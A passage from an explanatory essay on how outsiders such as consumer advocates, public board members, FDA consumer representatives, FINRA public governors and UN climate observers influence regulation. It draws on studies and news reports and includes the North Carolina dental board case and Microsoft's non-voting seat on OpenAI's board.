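Fremeth and colleagues collected all 1,349 major rate reviews of American electric utilities from 1980 to 2007. They compared the returns regulators allowed with and without a consumer advocate, adjusting for lasting differences between states and for interest rates, fuel costs, party control and other influences.

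In a simple version of this comparison, the return on equity is 0.33 percentage points lower with an advocate. But utilities start most reviews themselves, and if those facing an advocate file only when they expect a good result, the comparison understates the advocate's effect. Fremeth and colleagues corrected for this by estimating how likely each utility was to have a review in each year, and the difference rose to 0.45 points. For the average utility in 2007, with $1.75 billion of equity, that is $7.9 million a year, or 3.7% of operating income.

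Utilities were also 14 percentage points less likely to have a review in a given year if their state had an advocate. This is a large difference, since the average utility was reviewed only about every 3.6 years. Both effects were stronger for utilities with a larger share of their state's market, probably because a small advocate's office concentrates on the cases with the most customers. A utility that supplied a whole state had a return 0.59 points lower with an advocate.

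### Could something else explain the difference?

The adjustment for lasting differences does not account for a change of mood that may have produced both an advocate and a tougher commission around the same time. Holburn and Vanden Bergh found that sharp rises in fuel costs, as well as politics, helped predict when a state would create an advocate. Legislators angry about utility bills could also have pressed the commission directly at that time.

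The data poorly fit the most obvious political explanation, that Democrats created the advocates and also appointed stricter commissioners. Commissions with more Democrats allowed higher returns in the study by Fremeth and colleagues. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found some evidence of the reverse in a longer run of cases, so a commissioner's party doesn't seem to predict allowed returns reliably.

Fremeth and colleagues tried to account for changes of mood by using state ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against government agencies. States with an ombudsman were more likely to have an advocate, but ombudsmen take no part in rate cases. When they used only the differences in advocates that ombudsmen predict, they estimated an effect of 0.83 points. This check isn't very convincing, since they suggest that states create ombudsmen because they lean towards consumers, and that leaning could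 influence commissioners even without an advocate.

The data also allow only limited before-and-after comparison, despite covering 1,349 reviews. Of the 33 states that had created an advocate, 16 did so in the 1970s, before the data begin. Another seven did so in 1981, which leaves about a year of earlier reviews for comparison. An earlier study by Holburn and Spiller estimated the effect during the 1980s at 0.19 to 0.37 points. A reduction of 0.2 to 0.5 points is plausible, but the evidence doesn't support a much more precise estimate.

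The total effect on bills could be larger, because Fremeth and colleagues had no data on whether advocates shrink the rate base. Holburn and Vanden Bergh cite Glenn Woroch's finding that regulators kept more of the cost of nuclear plants out of customers' rates when advocates were heavily involved.

An advocate might not have the same effect elsewhere, because expert testimony is less useful where the regulator can ignore it. Fremeth and colleagues point out that British energy customers also have well-funded representatives, but that the British regulator has a weaker duty to answer the evidence they present.

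### Why utility profits are still high

American utilities still earn more than their shareholders seem to require. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimate that over three decades regulators allowed returns on equity 1 to 5 percentage points above the cost of equity. By their estimate, the excess costs electricity and gas customers about $7 billion a year, with a range of $3 billion to $11 billion.

Their main method starts with the return on a safe government bond and adds a reward for risk. Suppose the bond pays 4%, the stock market pays 5 points more, and utility shares carry 0.6 times the market's risk. Shareholders then need 4 + 0.6 × 5 = 7%, and a regulator who allows 9.5% is giving them 2.5 points too much. But a utility's expert might put the market's extra return at 6 points and the shares' risk at 0.9 times the market's. Shareholders would then need 9.4%, and the excess would be only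 0.1 points.

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis find an excess of 0.5 to 2 points even with assumptions at the high end of what the industry uses. Those assumptions also imply that regulators badly underpaid utilities in the 1980s, which is hard to believe given how much the utilities kept investing. The excess probably exists, but its size is uncertain.

If a state's advocate lowered the return by 0.45 points and an excess of 1 point remains, the advocate removed about 31% of the original excess. If 5 points remain, the advocate removed only about 8%. Most of the excess remains in either case, though the comparison is rough because the two studies cover different years and utilities.

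One reason is that utilities largely control when a case happens. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that allowed returns respond faster to increases in the cost of capital than to decreases. Utilities whose existing returns are generous wait longer before their next case.

Regulators reviewed rates less often where consumers had an advocate, so as interest rates fell after the early 1980s, customers could be left paying a return set when capital was more expensive. Advocates can ask a commission to open a case, but they rarely succeed because they have to prove that the utility earns too much.

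Delaware's public advocate is now trying to change prices. Marble reported in November that the advocate wanted regulators to lower Delmarva Power's return (*Delmarva Power profits may be too high, public advocate says*, 2026). Regulators then decided to hire a consultant to study the question for all the state's private utilities (Marble, *Delaware energy regulators to consider lowering Delmarva Power’s profit*, 2026). Delmarva can litigate too, and in September it sued over regulators' cuts to a temporary rate increase (Owens, *Delmarva Power sues to overturn interim rate cut*, 2026).

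In a bigger Maryland case, the electric company Pepco had a return of 9.5% and asked for 10.5%, while the state's advocate, the Office of People's Counsel, proposed 7.7%. In August 2026 the commission allowed 9.40%, according to WCBM's *Pepco customers to see smaller bill increase after Maryland regulators slash request* (2026). That was 1.1 points below Pepco's request but only 0.1 below its existing return. Washington Gas asked for 10.85% and also went from 9.50% to 9.40%, according to the Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *PSC issues decision in Washington Gas rate case*. The advocate may have helped prevent an increase in these cases, but it didn't get the large cut it thinks customers deserve.

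Mark Ellis, a former utility executive and now a consultant, told Utility Dive that regulators simply compromise between the two sides' figures. If he is right, a utility can cancel out the advocate's low figure by asking for more.

The rest of the Pepco ruling may have helped customers more. The commission refused to let the company charge for $164.9 million of capital spending, mostly on a substation project. At the 7.22% overall return it allowed, investors would initially have earned about $12 million a year on that money. But such refusals aren't always final. After an earlier Pepco case, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel noted in *Assisted by OPC’s advocacy, PSC rejects much of Pepco’s added rate hike* that the company could seek many of the rejected costs again later.

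Utilities reply that low returns scare off investors and make borrowing more expensive, which customers eventually pay for. There is some evidence for this, since credit agencies downgraded several Connecticut utilities and blamed an unsupportive regulatory environment. But this doesn't show that returns need to be as high as they are now. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that Britain attracted enough investment with allowed returns up to 4 percentage points lower than in the United States, although the two countries' industries differ in many ways.

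Advocates may do best when they litigate. Returns were about 0.3 points lower in fully litigated cases than in settled ones, though other differences between the cases could explain this. Katz and Schneider report that advocates now spend much more of their time in working groups, task forces and legislative hearings, where there is often no ruling to appeal.

### A public office or independent groups?

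A state could also pay existing consumer groups to take part. In *Preventing Capture Through Consumer Empowerment Programs* (2014), the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz distinguishes proxy advocates, which are government offices that represent consumers, from tripartite programmes, which support independent groups by giving them places on an advisory panel or reimbursing their costs. He studied both in insurance, where states also regulate companies. According to Carpenter and Moss's summary, he found that several programmes had considerable potential and that combining the two most successful forms could work especially well.

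The Texas Office of Public Insurance Counsel is a proxy advocate that reviews insurers' rates and policy terms, files objections and can join rate hearings as a party. Its *Agency Strategic Plan* (2024) reports funding of about $1.3 million a year for this work, from a 5.7-cent fee on certain policies, and claims that its rate reviews saved consumers almost $23 for every dollar spent. If that savings figure counts the whole difference between what insurers requested and what they got, it includes cuts that the regulator would have made anyway.

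An office like this depends on politicians for its survival. In 2008 the staff of a Texas review commission recommended abolishing it and moving its work into the insurance department, the agency it was supposed to challenge. The commission declined, according to Claims Journal's *Texas Commission Says Insurance Counsel Should Remain Independent* (2008). Congress and federal agencies set up several proxy advocates in the 1970s, but they were short-lived, as Stein explains in *Perilous Proxies*.

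Independent groups have more freedom but often much less time. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, whose members are the state regulators, has had consumer representatives since 1992 and pays for some of them to travel to its meetings. Schwarcz, who was one of the representatives, told PropertyCasualty360 (2009) that most of them had other jobs and could do little between meetings, unlike the insurers' lobbyists. Another representative, Birny Birnbaum, suggested funding a public advocate by collecting 50 cents from each insurance policy, almost nine times the Texas fee.

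This is probably why combining a public office with outside groups appeals to Schwarcz. The office can provide the lawyers and economists, and the groups can object when the office becomes timid or its budget is threatened.

### Who gains?

Consumer advocates may save households more at the expense of businesses than at the expense of utilities. Fremeth and colleagues estimate that the lower return on equity in states with an advocate saves a household only $6.12 a year. Household prices in those states were also lower relative to business prices, a difference worth $42 a year to a household. This calculation holds the utility's average price constant, so businesses pay the full $42. If both estimates are right, about 87% of a household's saving comes from businesses.

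The $42 estimate is much less certain than the $6.12 one. It relies on data from 1990 to 2007, when only California, Tennessee and Wyoming created advocates, so anything else that changed household prices in those three states could distort it.

A shift in favour of households may be fair, since large industrial customers can hire their own lawyers and may have pushed too much of the bill onto households before the advocate arrived. But a small bakery also pays the business rate and may have nobody to represent it. Maryland's office represents only residential customers, so it is doing its job when it favours them. Most advocates are supposed to represent every class of customer, but they may still favour households because the governors and attorneys general who appoint many of them need votes.

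Households disagree with one another too. In many states, households with solar panels can sell spare electricity to the grid at the full retail price, which can leave households without panels paying a larger share of the cost of the wires. Katz and Schneider found that advocates often try to understand both sides but concentrate on poorer customers, who have nobody else to argue for them.

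## Do public members change boards run by an industry or profession?

Many professional boards give outsiders a vote alongside the insiders, unlike a utility consumer advocate, who argues before a regulator from outside. The North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners, which licenses the state's dentists, had eight members: six practising dentists elected by the state's dentists, one dental hygienist elected by hygienists, and one "consumer" appointed by the governor.

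In the 1990s the state's dentists began whitening teeth, often for substantial fees. By 2003 people without a dental licence were offering it for less. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices, and the board chose one of its dentist members to lead an investigation. Neither the hygienist nor the consumer member took part in the investigation, according to the later Supreme Court opinion (reproduced on FindLaw). The board's chief operations officer said the board was "going forth to do battle" with the non-dentists.

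From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters telling teeth-whitening providers and their suppliers to stop, often warning that unlicensed dentistry was a crime, though state law didn't mention whitening. The board also persuaded the state's cosmetology board to warn cosmetologists against whitening teeth and advised shopping malls to consider expelling whitening kiosks, and the newcomers left the market.

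One lay vote did not prevent this, and probably couldn't have, because dentists held six of the board's eight votes. If the consumer member had joined the investigation, they could have asked for evidence that whitening harmed anyone, or complained in public, but they could not have stopped the letters. The board also avoided a stronger check by sending letters instead of making a formal rule, which would have needed approval from a commission whose members the legislature appoints.

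### What the Supreme Court required

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, took up the case in 2010. It found plenty of evidence that non-dentists could whiten teeth safely and ordered the board to stop sending the letters. The board argued that it was exempt as a state agency. Since 1943 the Supreme Court has exempted the states' own restrictions on competition from federal antitrust law, out of respect for their right to regulate.

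In *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the board by six votes to three. A private body can share a state's exemption from federal antitrust law only if the state has clearly adopted a policy of limiting competition and actively supervises how the body carries it out. The majority held that a state board also needs this supervision if active members of the occupation it regulates are a "controlling number" of its decision-makers.

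Under active supervision, someone outside the market reviews the substance of a decision, not just the procedure behind it, and can veto or change it. The supervisor must actually decide, because the possibility of a review is not enough. One consumer vote in eight clearly doesn't meet this standard. The ruling still allows a state to keep a dentist majority, but the state must either supervise the board or leave it exposed to antitrust law.

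Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought the new test was crude. He asked whether a minority could be "controlling" if it usually got its way or if a chair from the industry set the agenda. He also asked why the Court looked only at who sat on the board, since an industry can capture a regulator in many other ways. He defended the old arrangement on grounds of expertise, arguing that a dental board made up of accountants would be less likely to favour dentists but would know little about dentistry.

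The Goldwater Institute, a free-market group that wants more public members on licensing boards, responds to concerns about their lack of expertise by noting that judges also rule on subjects in which they aren't experts. The comparison is only partly convincing, because judges usually hear experts from both sides, while a lay member of a dental board may hear only from dentists and the board's own staff. A public majority would probably need independent advice to use its votes well.

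Few states changed the membership of their boards in response to the ruling, according to Slivinski's *Choosing the Gatekeepers*. The Cato Institute's *Case Against State Occupational Licensing Boards* puts the number of American licensing boards at more than 1,700 and estimates that the law requires a majority of licence holders on about 85% of them. Slivinski also found that in dozens of states the governor must choose some board members from a list that the profession's association draws up.

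Governors also leave public seats empty. The Badger Institute's *Wisconsin licensing boards are routinely in violation of law requiring public representation* counted at least 27 boards or councils that were breaking a decades-old state law requiring public members, including 11 that had none. Cato, Goldwater, the Badger Institute and Slivinski's publisher, the Pacific Legal Foundation, all campaign against strict licensing, but anyone can check their claims about who sits on a board.

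### Do boards with more public members behave differently?

The evidence on entry comes mainly from hairdressing and beauty work. The Center for the Study of Economic Liberty's *A Cosmetology Board Capture Index* (2020) scores each state's cosmetology board by how far licence holders and beauty-school owners dominate it. School owners have an especially direct interest because students pay them for the training the state requires. The eight states with the most captured boards required 50 more days of training than the national average. Using the same study, the Goldwater Institute reports that required training is about 340 days where insiders dominate least and 435 days, or 28% more, where they dominate completely.

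An extra three months of training is a serious burden for someone who wants to cut hair, but the boards may not have caused it. The index compares states at one point in time, and its result is presented as preliminary. Where salon owners and beauty schools are politically powerful, the legislature might create both a friendly board and long training requirements. Too few boards have public majorities for the comparison to show much about their effect. A before-and-after comparison may eventually be possible in Arizona, which passed a law in 2020 adding public members to a handful of boards.

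One worry about medical boards is that doctors go easy on other doctors. *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* (McIntosh, Pendo and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research that links members who aren't doctors to higher rates of severe discipline, such as the loss of a licence. But *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline* (Marc Law and Zeynep Hansen, 2010), which compared differently organised state boards between 1993 and 2003, found that public oversight had no apparent effect on how often boards disciplined doctors. Boards did discipline doctors more often when they were larger, had more staff or were more independent of the state government.

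Both findings could be true, since one concerns severe penalties and the other concerns discipline in general. Boards discipline only about 0.5% of doctors a year, so five extra cases in a state with 5,000 doctors would raise the rate by a fifth. Public members may affect medical discipline, but the evidence is weak.

A board's money and staff may matter more than how many public members it has. McIntosh and colleagues describe a Texas neurologist whom at least 17 patients accused of sexual misconduct. In 2004 the state medical board barred him from seeing female patients for ten years, but let him keep his licence. The board's former president said it couldn't afford expert witnesses and wanted to avoid an expensive appeal. In 2014 the board let him treat women again, and he lost his licence only in 2018, after a further complaint.

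The Federation of State Medical Boards recommends that a quarter of each board's members come from the public, which would be three people on a board of twelve. If the nine doctors split five to four, the three public members can decide the result by voting together. But if seven doctors agree, they have a majority without them. Public members therefore have no influence when doctors vote together, which is when patients most need it, and some influence when doctors are closely divided.

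*Privatizing Professional Licensing Boards* (1999) examined legal and medical boards in Georgia, California and Massachusetts. It warned that adding citizen members could be a "cosmetic change" that made the public more willing to accept a board without necessarily making the board serve the public. Arnstein had the same worry about seats without power. The North Carolina board also had a consumer member, but this did not persuade the FTC.

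### How consumer representatives vote on drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on some new drugs, usually the difficult ones. Most of the members are doctors or scientists, but each committee also has a consumer representative with a vote. The transcripts are public, so researchers can see how the representatives vote.

The National Center for Health Research's *FDA Advisory Committees*, published in 2006, took a random sample of six of the 16 drug committees and counted their votes on approval from 1998 to 2005:

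| Committee members | Votes for approval | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 210 of 288 | 73% |
| Scientists with a doctorate but no medical degree | 67 of 92 | 73% |
| Doctors who also had a scientific degree | 71 of 89 | 80% |
| Consumer representatives | 27 of 36 | 75% |

The researchers expected consumer representatives to vote differently, but they didn't. However, with only 36 votes, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 60% to 90%, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. The data are also more than twenty years old.

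A representative who votes with the doctors may still be serving consumers, who want new treatments as well as protection from dangerous drugs. A representative who asks a good question may also change the doctors' votes, but if everyone then votes the same way, that influence won't show in the count. The worry is that representatives simply go along with the majority. Two thirds of the committees' recommendations to approve a drug were unanimous, and some members never voted with the minority. In 1999 a committee unanimously backed the painkiller Vioxx, which the manufacturer later withdrew after researchers linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

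One representative can rarely change the result. *Characteristics and conflicts of interest* (Khan, Elsolh and colleagues, 2021) examined 34 votes that the FDA's committee on stomach and bowel medicines held on proposed uses of drugs between 1998 and 2018. Consumer representatives cast 28 of the 476 individual votes, or 5.9%.

Some of the representatives also have links to the industry. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, checked 234 FDA meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 17.4% of them, the consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies that year. Patient representatives, who speak for people with the disease in question, had such ties at 25.8% of meetings. At 10.7% of meetings, one or the other belonged to a group funded by the company whose drug was under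 review.

Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether these ties changed anyone's vote. A patient group may want a drug approved because its members are ill, regardless of who funds it. But the public often can't judge whether funding played a role, because many representatives' links to these groups were not disclosed at the meetings. The FDA's disclosure form covers such links in a section called "Other Involvements", which makes up about 2% of the form. The agency has concentrated on direct payments to scientists, but a company can also form an indirect financial tie to a consumer representative by funding a group the representative helps to run.

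The committees can only advise. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that the FDA followed its advisers in most cases between 2010 and 2021, but consulted them less often over time. When they disagreed, the FDA favoured approval more often than the advisers did.

### FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) gives the public a much larger share of board seats than a licensing board does. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a non-profit that American brokerage firms fund to write and enforce rules for them. Public governors must outnumber industry governors on its board.

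FINRA lists 11 public seats, one more than the industry's ten, and a seat for its chief executive. In September 2024 it had 12 public seats on a board of 23, so the public governors could win any majority vote if they all agreed. Now they need one more vote, because 11 out of 22 is only half. FINRA could restore their majority without changing its structure, since its *Election Notice* (2026) allows a board of up to 25 with the same ten industry seats.

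Brokerage firms elect seven of the industry governors. The board appoints the other three and all the public governors from candidates its nominating committee proposes. Investors, whom the public governors are supposed to protect, don't vote for any governors. The chair, who may influence what the board discusses, is an industry governor from the brokerage firm Raymond James.

A public governor can't have a material business relationship with a brokerage firm, but may have worked for one in the past. Tim Carter was chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler, and Moira Kilcoyne was chief information officer at Morgan Stanley. Three others are former senior securities regulators, including two who ran the trading and markets division of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees FINRA. Heather Traeger is the top lawyer at the Texas teachers'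 pension fund. FINRA doesn't list any of the 11 as working for a consumer group.

InvestmentNews' *Finra names new members to its board* described three new governors as "seasoned industry veterans", although two of them were filling public seats. Industry veterans are harder to mislead than the residents whom officials outvoted and outfoxed in Arnstein's examples. But someone who has spent a career in finance may sincerely believe that what is good for brokers is good for investors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes a related worry, "composition drift", in which public members' changing conflicts of interest gradually move a board away from the public's priorities.

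### Is FINRA captured?

The case for FINRA depends less on its public governors than on the SEC. Brokers contribute money and expertise, but the SEC, a public agency, has final authority. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, FINRA must submit rule changes to the SEC, which publishes them for comment and must approve most of them before they take effect. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules, inspect its work and review its penalties.

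This comes close to what the Supreme Court asked of North Carolina. The SEC isn't a broker, it examines the substance of a rule, and it can reject the rule. If FINRA's board wanted to drive out cheaper competitors with a new rule, it would have to defend that rule in public to an agency that could reject it, which the dental board never had to do.

Critics of FINRA mostly object to its enforcement. Kahn's article *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) collects the main complaints. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it over small investors. Whistleblowers claim that it does little about problem brokers at the biggest firms. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, thinks that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to follow the rules. For example, a firm that expects a $6 million fine every three years has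 no financial reason to spend $3 million a year on avoiding it, because the fine works out to only $2 million a year.

FINRA can also label high-risk firms as "restricted", which warns investors about them. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA didn't label any firms in the first year, although SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises law firms that work on securities lawsuits, so it isn't neutral, and FINRA may have had information that SLCG didn't. Still, it's surprising that FINRA didn't use its new power at all that year.

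This evidence doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's strict test for capture, because it doesn't show that the industry's efforts caused the leniency. Low fines could also result from caution or a lack of staff. The public governors' contribution is also hard to measure, because American brokers answer to the same board and we have no similar group without public governors for comparison. Weak capture seems more likely than either side's stronger claim.

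The SEC is also less able to correct lenient enforcement than bad rules. A broker whom FINRA fines can ask the SEC to review the penalty, but a customer generally can't ask it to review a fine that was too small or FINRA's failure to investigate. The SEC can step in on its own, but only if it notices the problem. A public governor can raise such a case with the board. Under Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme, an investors' group with FINRA's files and the right to sue could pursue the broker without having to win a vote.

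## What does an observer without a vote gain?

Observers usually have the weakest kind of outsider seat, because they can't vote. At the UN climate talks, governments make every decision, while thousands of campaign groups, companies, universities and trade unions watch. The UNFCCC (2025), the UN body that runs the talks, admits any qualified organisation unless at least a third of the governments present object.

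### What observers get, and where it stops

Observers at the climate talks can listen to open meetings, read drafts, suggest wording to delegates and approach them in the corridors. They sometimes speak, and made 136 statements at plenary meetings in 2024 and 2025. But UNFCCC's *Arrangements for intergovernmental meetings* (2026) counts 4,081 admitted organisations, and in negotiation meetings they have only one seat for each of nine "constituencies", broad groups such as business, environmental campaigners, Indigenous peoples and youth. On average, more than 400 organisations share a seat.

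Observers can also tell the public what happened. According to *Who gets a seat at the table?* (Gilliver, 2026), the Climate Action Network (CAN), which links more than 2,500 groups, has briefed the press daily at UN climate talks for three decades. It also hands out mocking "Fossil of the Day" awards. Saudi Arabia received one at COP28, the 2023 summit, for resisting language on phasing out fossil fuels (*Obstruction in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, 2025).

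The main limit on what observers gain is that governments do much of the real negotiating in small informal groups that observers can't enter. At the Copenhagen summit in 2009, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the core of the final accord among themselves, without observers or most other governments in the room.

### The Kimberley Process

The Kimberley Process is an international scheme to keep "conflict diamonds" off the market, and campaigners helped start it. In 1998 the British group Global Witness published an investigation into how Angolan rebels used diamonds to fund their war. Other campaigners then exposed a similar trade in Sierra Leone, and jewellers began to fear a boycott. Governments, companies and campaigners met in Kimberley, South Africa, in 2000, and the scheme began in 2003. Each participating government certifies that its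 rough diamond exports are free of conflict diamonds and refuses to trade rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme.

Only governments decide, and they need consensus, so any one of them can block a change. The World Diamond Council, which represents the industry, and a coalition of civil society groups are observers. They sit on working groups and can join the missions that check a country's controls.

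The scheme had some early success. In 2004 it expelled the Republic of Congo, which couldn't explain where its diamond exports came from. Civil society groups also documented smuggling from Venezuela, but governments were slow to act on it.

In 2008 Zimbabwe's army took over the Marange diamond fields and killed about 200 miners, according to human rights groups. Campaigners reported the killings, forced labour and smuggling, and in 2009 the scheme restricted exports from Marange. The next year, Zimbabwean police arrested Farai Maguwu, a local researcher who had met the scheme's monitor, and held him for more than a month. In November 2011 the governments agreed to let Marange exports resume. Global Witness left the scheme a month later, saying that it had failed to deal with Zimbabwe, Venezuela and Côte d'Ivoire and no longer gave buyers any real assurance.

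The definition of a conflict diamond was part of the problem, because it covers only diamonds that rebels or their allies use to pay for wars against legitimate governments. A diamond from a field where soldiers had killed miners could therefore receive a valid certificate.

The observers have tried for years to widen this definition. In 2018 the civil society coalition, the World Diamond Council and Canada jointly proposed adding widespread violence, forced labour and the worst forms of child labour, but other governments strongly resisted, according to IPIS, a research group in the coalition. Another attempt failed in 2019. In May 2025 an association of 15 African producing countries proposed its own wording. Jeweller Magazine describes the expanded definition as covering militias, mercenaries, private security companies and other non-state groups.

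That left out government forces. At the Dubai meeting that November, Western countries wanted to include them, while many African producers argued that this would politicise the scheme and undermine their sovereignty, according to IDEX Online's *WDC Chief*. The civil society coalition said vetoes came from all sides.

The latest attempt failed in New Delhi on 4 December 2026. Ronnie VanderLinden, the World Diamond Council's president, had asked governments for "a decision on two words". IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition* reports that he didn't say afterwards who had prevented agreement. The civil society coalition said the participants couldn't even agree whether to acknowledge concerns that diamonds help finance Russia's war in Ukraine.

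The observers' lack of a vote explains only some of these failures. The World Diamond Council failed too, even though it represents the industry that the scheme regulates. Under a consensus rule, a vote would have let civil society block the return of Marange diamonds in 2011, but it wouldn't have helped to widen the definition, because every government would still have had a veto.

Leaving didn't fix the scheme either. Global Witness could keep publishing investigations from London without a seat, so it gave up relatively little. A small group near a mine may get more from staying, because the scheme's meetings are probably one of the few places where its government has to listen to it.

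### Do observers change climate agreements?

*Public pressure versus lobbying* (Rietig, 2011), one of the more careful studies of this question, traced what environmental groups told governments and looked for signs that it had changed the negotiations. Between 2009 and 2011, Rietig interviewed 28 government delegates and 11 people from environmental groups, collected 51 detailed survey responses, and observed 85 meetings, press conferences and protests.

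She concluded that lobbyists who worked inside the conference centre usually had little influence. They did better if they were recognised experts, if they reached a government before it settled its national position, or if a delegation trusted them enough to bring them in as advisers. Starting at the summit is often too late, which is a problem for most observers, since the UNFCCC cites research that about 65% of the organisations attend only one session.

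Rietig thought campaign groups had the most influence when they worked with the media to put public pressure on governments. Protests needed to be peaceful, have a clear message, get favourable coverage and attract enough people to represent a majority of voters. The Copenhagen summit drew very large protests but produced a weak accord, so even strong public pressure may not be enough. The study relies partly on what participants said about their own influence, which they may have misjudged.

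A more hopeful case is the 2015 Paris Agreement, which has a separate article on "loss and damage", meaning the harm from climate change that countries can't avoid or adapt to. Many campaign groups had demanded one. Allan and Hadden (2017), in *Exploring the framing power of NGOs in global climate politics*, argue that the groups gained influence by presenting the issue as a matter of justice. This brought more media attention and helped them form alliances with vulnerable countries, which had a say in the decision. Allan and Hadden don't claim that the campaign alone was enough to produce the article.

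### Industry observes too

Observer seats are open to powerful groups too. Oil companies and their trade associations can get them through the business constituency, and governments can also bring industry guests. Campaigners counted 503 fossil fuel lobbyists at the 2021 summit and 1,602 at COP30 in 2025, according to *Stadig flere fossillobbyister finner veien til COP* (Tveitdal, 2026). The coalition Kick Big Polluters Out (2025) reported that lobbyists made up one in every 25 participants at COP30, the largest share it had recorded. Some of the increase since 2021 may come from better records, because the UN now publishes the names of more guests and asks who they work for.

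Kick Big Polluters Out published a different kind of count for COP31, held in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026. *Big Polluters at the COP31 climate talks* (2026) lists 103 companies and industry groups with records of opposing climate policy, 60 of them from the fossil fuel industry. Of the 501 delegates whose route into the talks it gives, 203 (41%) came through non-governmental organisations. Another 222 had "party overflow" badges, which governments give to guests outside their main teams, 45 were guests of Türkiye and 31 were on official negotiating teams.

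The government badges may be more useful. According to *EU brings fewer fossil fuel lobbyists to COP31 following public pressure* (Sabido, 2026), overflow badges give access to private negotiating spaces and government-only areas. An oil executive with one can therefore get closer to the talks than most campaigners can.

These counts don't show what the lobbyists achieved. The Norwegian climate researcher Bård Lahn told Tveitdal that he sees less reason to worry, because many of the companies come to promote themselves as green. Someone at a trade fair stand and someone advising a minister each count as one lobbyist, though the second probably matters much more.

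### Why organisations let observers in

Outsiders have gained access to international organisations well beyond the climate talks. The political scientist Jonas Tallberg and colleagues studied the formal access that 298 bodies in 50 international organisations gave to campaign groups, companies and other private actors between 1950 and 2010. Access grew in every policy area and region they examined. It grew most where an organisation needed outsiders' expertise or help and where more of its member states were democracies, and less where governments worried about sovereignty. Access tended to be weakest at the stage where governments make decisions.

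So governments seem to admit observers mainly when observers are useful to them. Tallberg and colleagues later surveyed more than 400 non-governmental organisations and found that those that gave officials information tended to get more access and report more influence. Trading information for access is reasonable, but it favours groups that can pay for research. It may also discourage criticism, because an observer who embarrasses officials risks losing their trust.

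Powerful companies sometimes want observer seats too. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. After Altman returned, Microsoft got a non-voting seat on the new board, so its representative could attend meetings and see confidential information.

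Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while competition authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union were examining the two companies' relationship. Microsoft said the new board had made good progress and it no longer needed the seat. The scrutiny was probably a factor, though the authorities were examining the whole partnership, not just the seat. OpenAI said it would hold regular meetings with its main partners and investors instead.

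Microsoft could make good use of what it learned as an observer because OpenAI depended on its money and computing power. If it disliked a plan, it could object in private before the board voted. A consumer group in the same seat would have had no such leverage, and the board's confidentiality rules would probably have stopped it from going to the press. An observer seat with a duty of secrecy is therefore much more useful to a powerful partner than to a campaign group.

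### When does exposure change a decision?

Exposure should change an insider's decision when the expected loss from blame is greater than the gain from going ahead. Suppose a government gains 10 by blocking an agreement and would lose 30 if it were publicly blamed. Then it should back down if it thinks the chance of being blamed is more than one in three. If the talks move behind closed doors and that chance falls to 20%, the expected loss is only 6, so the government blocks the agreement. If ten governments block it together and share the blame equally, each loses only 3 even if everyone finds out.

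Observers most easily win concessions that require insiders to give up little. In June 2026 the UN gave CAN's international body only five press conference slots for a session of climate talks. After a public complaint spread online, the UN added two. It said it had been making room for smaller organisations, which is plausible given how many now attend.

Campaigners have had mixed results when they ask for more. Sabido's coalition publicised how many fossil fuel lobbyists European governments were bringing to the talks and asked them to stop. By the coalition's count, France brought 22 to COP30 and 17 to COP31, the European Commission brought none for the third year in a row, and Italy went from 12 to 50. The pressure clearly didn't work on Italy, though some of its increase may be because Antalya, which hosted COP31, is much closer to Europe than COP30's host city in Brazil. That also makes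 the French decrease a little more impressive.

Insiders can also make exposure harder. According to *UN Fails to Disclose Company Names on Biodiversity Summit Delegates List* (Sherrington, Carlile and Wear, 2026), the UN's biodiversity body removed company affiliations from the list of delegates at its October 2026 summit. To produce a similar count without them, campaigners have to look up hundreds of people one by one.

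Even when everything happens in public, people may disagree about whom to blame, and a government that faces many competing explanations can usually find one that suits it. COP31 ended without agreement on its main text. The EU and some island states blamed the text's failure to name fossil fuels, while the African Group blamed rich countries for not paying what they had promised. The COP Observatory's *Who gets to explain a failure?* (2026) describes how EU representatives walked out to waiting cameras while developing countries were still talking about money inside. Some reports said 130 countries had rejected the deal, but about that many had signed an earlier letter, and far fewer objected in the hall. Carbon Brief's *Civil society hits out at ‘terrible COP’ that is ‘abject failure’* (2026) reports that two days earlier, an observer from the Women and Gender Constituency had accused countries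 including Norway, the UK, Canada, Japan, Australia and Türkiye of blocking progress.

The insiders also have to depend on the audience. The early campaign against conflict diamonds threatened jewellers' sales, and governments had little reason to defend rebels, so a ban suited almost everyone with a say. If the definition of conflict diamonds were widened to include soldiers, some governments would have to accept limits on their own forces and diamond income. Shoppers abroad can't vote those governments out, and few know which country a diamond came from.

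## What has joint governance by governments, employers and workers achieved, and whom did it leave out?

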